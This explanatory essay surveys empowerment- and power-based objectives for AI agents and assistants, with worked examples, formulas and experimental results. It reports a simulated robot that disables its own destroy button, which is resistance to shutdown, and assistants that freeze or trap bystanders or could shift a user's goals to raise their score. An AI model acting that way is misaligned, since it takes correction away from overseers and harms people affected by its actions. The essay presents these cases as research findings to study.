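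Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, removed empowerment from the reward. He points out that an agent has to relearn its values before a change in a bonus's weight takes effect, and that a bonus can leave the agent with a policy that doesn't serve the original task. In his method, a policy trained on the task reward proposes several actions. A learned model predicts each action's outcome, and the agent tends to choose the action whose predicted outcome is most distinctive. The score for distinctiveness is close to d(a) in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with a horizon of one step. A single setting controls how strongly this score affects the agent's choice.

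The best setting depended on the task. When a cart started with its pole upright and only had to keep it there, the agent did best without empowerment. When a point had to reach a target from a random position, a strong preference for distinctive outcomes worked best. On three harder walking and running tasks, Kobayashi drew the setting at random for each episode. This worked best for a cheetah and second best for a two-legged walker, while a quadruped ended up doing best without empowerment. He tested all the agents with the preference switched off, so empowerment could help only by changing the experience they had learned from.

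### If the goal is known, why seek empowerment?

A critic can object that a known goal makes empowerment redundant, because a reward maximiser already keeps options open when they are worth having. If the reward function is complete and the agent knows how the world works, adding empowerment cannot improve the optimal policy and may make it worse, as it did in the grid worlds.

The objection is correct under these assumptions, so a defender has to show that real agents don't meet them. Catenacci Volpi and Polani reply that an agent keeps its empowerment to use later, when someone gives it a new task. They also expect more robust behaviour. Other researchers use empowerment mainly for exploration, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, credits it with better exploration and quick adaptation to new tasks. The evidence for exploration, adaptation to new tasks and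 robustness differs a good deal.

The best-supported use of empowerment is exploration. An agent that is still learning doesn't have the optimal policy yet, so the objection doesn't apply to it. With empowerment, Leibfried's robots made early gains and Garg's agents learned faster in five experiments. In the tool experiments described earlier, agents with an empowerment bonus needed about a third as many episodes to learn as agents without one. But the benefit is temporary, which is why Garg and colleagues could switch off the bonus halfway through training. It also varies by task, and Kobayashi's agents sometimes did better without empowerment.

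It is plausible that empowerment helps an agent prepare for new goals, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment with the moving goal, the agent that kept its options open did only slightly better at best, even though the goal always moved and was equally likely to move anywhere. Schneider and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they trained agents on empowerment alone and then changed only the reward function. However, their agents had no goal during the first stage, so the result doesn't show that an agent should sacrifice reward on its current task to prepare for the next. An agent that knew how likely its goal was to change could also plan for this, keeping its options open exactly as far as doing so increased its expected reward.

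Empowerment could make an agent more robust, meaning better able to cope with a world that differs from its model. A reward maximiser is indifferent between states A and C because it needs only one useful outcome, but goal-directed empowerment with a threshold of 1.0 ranks C higher. If each useful outcome turns out to be unavailable half the time, independently of the others, an agent in A has no useful outcome left in one case out of 16, compared with one in 256 for an agent in C. A reward maximiser that knew about these failures would also choose C, so empowerment has an advantage here only if the agent's model leaves them out.

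None of the grid-world experiments tested whether control protects an agent from surprises. The agent that avoided slippery cells had an accurate model of how slippery they were, and under that model its detour lowered its expected reward, so the experiment shows only that the agent prefers control. The table-tennis study comes closer, because an opponent can do things that a robot's model doesn't predict, but it used variety of outcomes as a substitute for empowerment.

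## What if the goals are uncertain, or belong to someone else?

A delivery robot may know the ten addresses on its round without knowing which of them will order next. It can't set a threshold on reward, because it doesn't yet have a single reward function, but it does know something about what it will have to do. One way to use this knowledge is to score each state by how well the agent could pursue every goal it might turn out to have, giving likelier goals more weight:

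$$S(s) = \sum_g w(g)\, V(s,g)$$

Here w(g) is the probability that g will be the goal, and V(s,g) is how well the agent would do from state s if it knew that g was the goal. If each goal is to bring about one outcome, V is the agent's highest achievable probability of bringing it about. Like empowerment, this measure counts abilities, but an ability adds to the score only if the agent might need it for a likely goal.

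### How much weight the injuries can carry

The example with states A, B and C has 20 different outcomes, of which eight are useful and twelve are injuries. All eight useful outcomes are available in C, four of them are also available in both A and B, and the injuries are available only in B. Suppose the goal will be one of these 20 outcomes and the agent can always reach any outcome available in its state. A state's score is then the total weight of its available outcomes.

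| Total weight on injuries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (all 20 outcomes equally likely) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, the agent goes to B, as it would if it maximised empowerment. If it knows that nobody will ask for an injury, it goes to C, and B is no better than A. If the injuries have a total weight of w, B scores (1 + w)/2 and C scores 1 − w, so the agent goes to B when w is more than a third. At that threshold, the agent considers each injury a third as likely to be the goal as each useful outcome. An agent can therefore be quite wrong about its goals and still avoid B.

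Adding more kinds of injury doesn't help B if their total weight stays the same. With 10% of the weight on injuries, B scores 0.55 whether it offers twelve injuries or twelve million. But the designer has to fix that total in advance. If the designer instead makes each injury 1% as likely as each useful outcome, 400 kinds of injury together get a third of the weight, and B ties with C again. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes, as with the grains of sand.

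Turner and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which they call POWER, to study whether optimal agents tend to seek control. They replace the list of goals with a probability distribution D over reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^{*}_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

V*ᵣ(s) is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and acts optimally for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If the agent earns one point per step for staying in the outcome someone asked for, its POWER in A, B and C equals the scores in the table. Whether POWER favours useless control therefore depends entirely on D. The isotropic rewards in the theorem by Ji and colleagues, which treat all states alike, correspond to the first row.

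### Learning the goal later

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, the hackathon paper, proposes averaging over possible utility functions U in the same way. It stresses that this differs from maximising the average of those functions, because the agent expects to learn later what it wants. The difference lies in whether the agent chooses its policy π after it learns the goal or before:

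$$\sum_U p(U) \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \quad \text{compared with} \quad \max_{\pi} \sum_U p(U)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

If each of the eight useful outcomes is equally likely to be the goal, the first quantity is 1 in C and 1/2 in A. The second is 1/8 in both, because the agent has to pick one outcome without knowing which is the goal. So an agent that will never find out which outcome someone wants has no reason to prefer C.

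The paper demonstrates this in a version of Sokoban in which the player must push each box onto a target of the same colour. One box shows its colour only after two steps. A trained agent waited for the colour to appear instead of making a push it might not be able to undo.

In a second puzzle, which the paper works through by hand, a helper can push a box for someone else. If it pushes the box into a large room, the person can then put it in eight places, compared with only two or three if it pushes the box into a corridor. But the targets are all in the corridor, so the push that leaves the person with more options makes their goal impossible.

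The paper also criticises measures that count reachable states, because they include states a person can reach only in principle. Someone who can't solve a Rubik's cube could still reach any arrangement by some series of turns, but they can't aim for a particular one. A helper could raise such a count by making the world more chaotic, but it would gain nothing from this if V measured what the person would achieve when they tried.

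The paper leaves open where the weights should come from. For safety, it suggests a diverse set of utility functions with roughly equal probabilities, but in the example above equal probabilities send the agent to B. Its suggestion to let people submit their own utility functions is more promising, because few people would ask for a broken arm.

An assistant might also influence a person's goals. Someone in A scores 0.5 because half the outcomes they might want are unavailable there. If the assistant talks them out of wanting those outcomes, their score rises to 1, although they have gained no new ability. The paper suggests limiting how fast the weights can change, for instance to a certain number of bits per year. This would slow manipulation, but also honest learning about what people want.

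### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do without weights. They want AI systems to increase the power of people, which they define as roughly the number of goals a person can reach:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

V is now the probability that the person attains goal g, taking into account their mistakes, what other people do and how the robot will behave. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment in a deterministic world. If ζ is 1, the sum is the number of goals times the goal-weighted score with equal weights.

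Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, usually at 2, so that the robot prefers reliable options. Two certain outcomes then add up to 2, while four outcomes with a 50% chance each add up to 1. A person with two options that each work 90% of the time has 0.70 bits of power and 0.53 bits of empowerment.

In a small grid world, a robot learned to increase the power of a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

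The measure also depends on how well people choose. In the paper's model, a person gives the option they want a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1, then picks at random in proportion to the weights. A robot that can offer any number of options offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) of them. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is 19 options, and the person picks the one they want only 53% of the time. With five options they would pick it 83% of the time, but the robot offers 19 because the measure then gives the person 2.4 bits of power instead of 1.8.

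If the person chooses poorly, B's injuries can lower its score by making it harder to pick the intended option. At a β of 2, C gives 1.08 bits of power and B only 0.80, but at a β of 3, B is ahead again with 2.39 bits to C's 2.14. Twelve additional useful options would interfere just as much, so the measure still doesn't distinguish injuries from useful outcomes.

### Neutrality between goals

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived almost the same formula from axioms. Each goal now has a capability, the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. A person's power has to satisfy seven conditions:

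- Neutrality: power depends on how many goals the person can attain and how well, but not on which goals they are.
- Power changes continuously and rises whenever any capability rises.
- If two situations are equally good for one goal, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
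- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- If a person acts in two worlds that don't affect each other, their power in the two adds up.

The first four conditions imply that power is some increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. The preference for reliability makes each term a convex function of the capability for that goal, and the condition on delay then requires the term to be that capability raised to an exponent ζ above 1. The last condition requires the increasing function to be a logarithm, because someone who can reach n goals in one world and m in another can reach nm pairs of goals, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

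Neutrality brings back the original problem, because it requires a person's power to stay the same if we swap "arm broken" and "arm holding a tool". A person who chooses perfectly has 4 bits of power in B and 3 in C.

How the goals are divided up also matters. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider making every possible state a goal instead. This takes the choice away from whoever writes the list, but every arrangement of a few grains of sand would then count as a goal.

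The consequences are less severe than for a robot that practises its skills at random, because a person in B who doesn't want an injury can choose something else. But they still lose the four useful outcomes that only C offers, and they may choose an injury by mistake.

### A pill that causes a permanent coma

Heitzig and Potham work out when their robot would give a person a dangerous option, a pill that causes a permanent coma. An awake person can reach the equivalent of x goals, and a person in a coma can reach only one, staying alive. Having the pill adds the goal of falling into a coma, which is worth v, a number between 0 and 1. The person takes the pill with probability p in each time step.

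In their numerical example, the robot loses 1/X points per step, where X is the number of goals the person can currently reach. If x is 100 and v is close to 1, the robot loses 0.0100 points per step when the person doesn't have the pill, 0.0099 when they do, and 1 when they are in a coma. Handing over the pill therefore gains the robot about 0.0001 points per step but risks losing almost a full point in every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot hands it over only if p is below about one in a million.

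The neutral measure gets this case right because a coma removes nearly all of the person's other options. But the same calculation gives a worse answer for someone with few options to lose. If x is 2, the robot hands over the pill whenever p is below about 1 in 300. Someone with a chance of about 1 in 300 of taking the pill at each step has a 29% chance of taking it within 100 steps.

Now suppose the pill causes a day of severe pain but leaves every goal attainable. Having the pill gives the person another option, and taking it doesn't reduce their power, so the robot would hand it over no matter how likely they were to take it.

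Weighting goals by their plausibility would help here, and the supplement to the 2025 paper discusses a version of the sum that does this. If the goal of being in pain had no weight, the robot would gain nothing by handing over the second pill, but it would also have no reason to withhold it.

### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

Other researchers have built assistants that maximise a person's empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, or an approximation of it. They did this because an assistant usually doesn't know what its user wants. An early method, *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020), simulates a person who acts at random and measures how much the final states vary. In one test, an assistant helped to control a simulated lander. When empowerment had too much weight, the lander kept hovering instead of landing, much like the agent that stopped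 in front of a tunnel on the way to its goal.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random simulation with the person's actual behaviour. Its method, ESR, maximises the person's effective empowerment. Like EELMA, ESR compares predictions of future states made with and without the person's action. The assistant's reward increases with how much the action improves the prediction.

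#### A bound on the person's reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between the person's effective empowerment 𝓔, added up over time with discounting, and the reward J that the person earns on average:

$$J \;\geq\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

β again measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Four times as much empowerment doubles the guaranteed reward. The bound holds for long enough horizons, and it assumes that the person and the assistant can together reach every state. It also assumes that the person's possible rewards favour no state, as the theorem by Ji and colleagues does, so it doesn't cover a world in which most states are irrelevant.

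#### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in a grid world where the assistant could move blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, and AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate people took the human player's place. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

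| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen. In the ring-shaped one, the assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. But ESR's advantage over inferring rewards is less impressive than it looks, because that method did no better than random actions in two of the kitchens and only slightly better in the third. The tests also involved no real people, and ESR requires observing the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

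#### Options the person never uses

Effective empowerment partly solves the problem of useless options, because options the person never uses don't add to it. Suppose a person chooses equally often among the useful outcomes and never chooses an injury. Their effective empowerment is then 2 bits in B and 3 bits in C, so the assistant takes them to C. The assistant doesn't need a model of the person's goals to do this, but it does use information about those goals from the person's behaviour.

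That behaviour also includes mistakes. If the person accidentally picks an injury 20% of the time in B, their effective empowerment there is 3.04 bits, and the assistant prefers B again. By contrast, someone who always wants and chooses the same outcome has no effective empowerment in any state, because their choice never varies. The assistant then can't tell a good state from a bad one, and it could raise its reward by making the person less consistent.

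Myers and colleagues point out that maximising empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. A family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children.

### What happens to everyone else?

A home or a hospital contains people other than the one a robot assists. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how the robot's help affects them, using a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each grid world has a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to increase the user's empowerment. The user and the bystander don't compete, and in the example grids they can stand on the goal square at the same time. In one grid, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, which helped the user but blocked the bystander.

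To find out how common this is, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For comparison, they trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
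|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box blocking the way out wouldn't have helped the user.

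Knowing more about the user's goal didn't protect the bystander. The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could be due to chance, but in the last two rows the goal-inferring assistant did far more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed the interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop them.

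Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no obviously correct way to weight the two people.

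Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that gives more protection to people with little power. If Iₕ is the power of person h in bits, the total for everyone is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where ξ sets how much the robot dislikes inequality. Suppose two people have one bit each and ξ is 1. The sum inside the logarithm is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum is more than 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot therefore never makes this trade. With three people it might, because two people who each go from one bit to more than two bits can outweigh the one who loses everything. Raising ξ to 2 prevents the trade even if three others gain. The grid-world test of the 2025 measure included only one person, so it doesn't show how well such a rule works in practice.

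### The case for leaving goals out

A defender of neutrality can point out that guessing people's goals is risky. Heitzig and Potham argue that preferences change, that the same behaviour can fit different preferences, and that any prediction of them is uncertain. Several of these researchers warn that an assistant can do harm by pursuing a wrong guess. A neutral assistant doesn't need to guess, and it has no reason to talk people into goals that are easier to satisfy, because the goals it counts never change.

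Weights can also impose someone else's idea of what is worth wanting. An assistant that gave no weight to crashing a bicycle would serve most people well, but it would have no reason to preserve a stunt performer's ability to crash on purpose. A neutral assistant would count that ability like any other.

This is a good argument for keeping some weight on unusual goals, but neutrality still imposes some preferences. An assistant that discouraged a couple from having a child would be imposing a preference for keeping options open. The robot in the two papers by Heitzig and Potham, which can disable its own pause and destroy buttons, might also overrule what people want to do with it. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working if the person was unlikely to press it too often, but it disabled the destroy button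 unless the chance of anyone using it was negligible. The robot treats being able to destroy it as one more option for the person, and weighs that option against all the help it could still give.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise for later work. The robot would start out neutral and adjust the weights as it observes the person. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an ordinary assistant rather than a machine that only empowers people. But because the weights could change, the robot would again have something to gain from influencing what people want.

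In the example with A, B and C, such a robot would need to learn very little before it preferred C. If it weights the 20 outcomes equally, the odds that the person wants an injury are 3 to 2, and it prefers C once those odds fall below 1 to 2. One observation would be enough if it were more than three times as likely to come from someone who wants a useful outcome as from someone who wants an injury.
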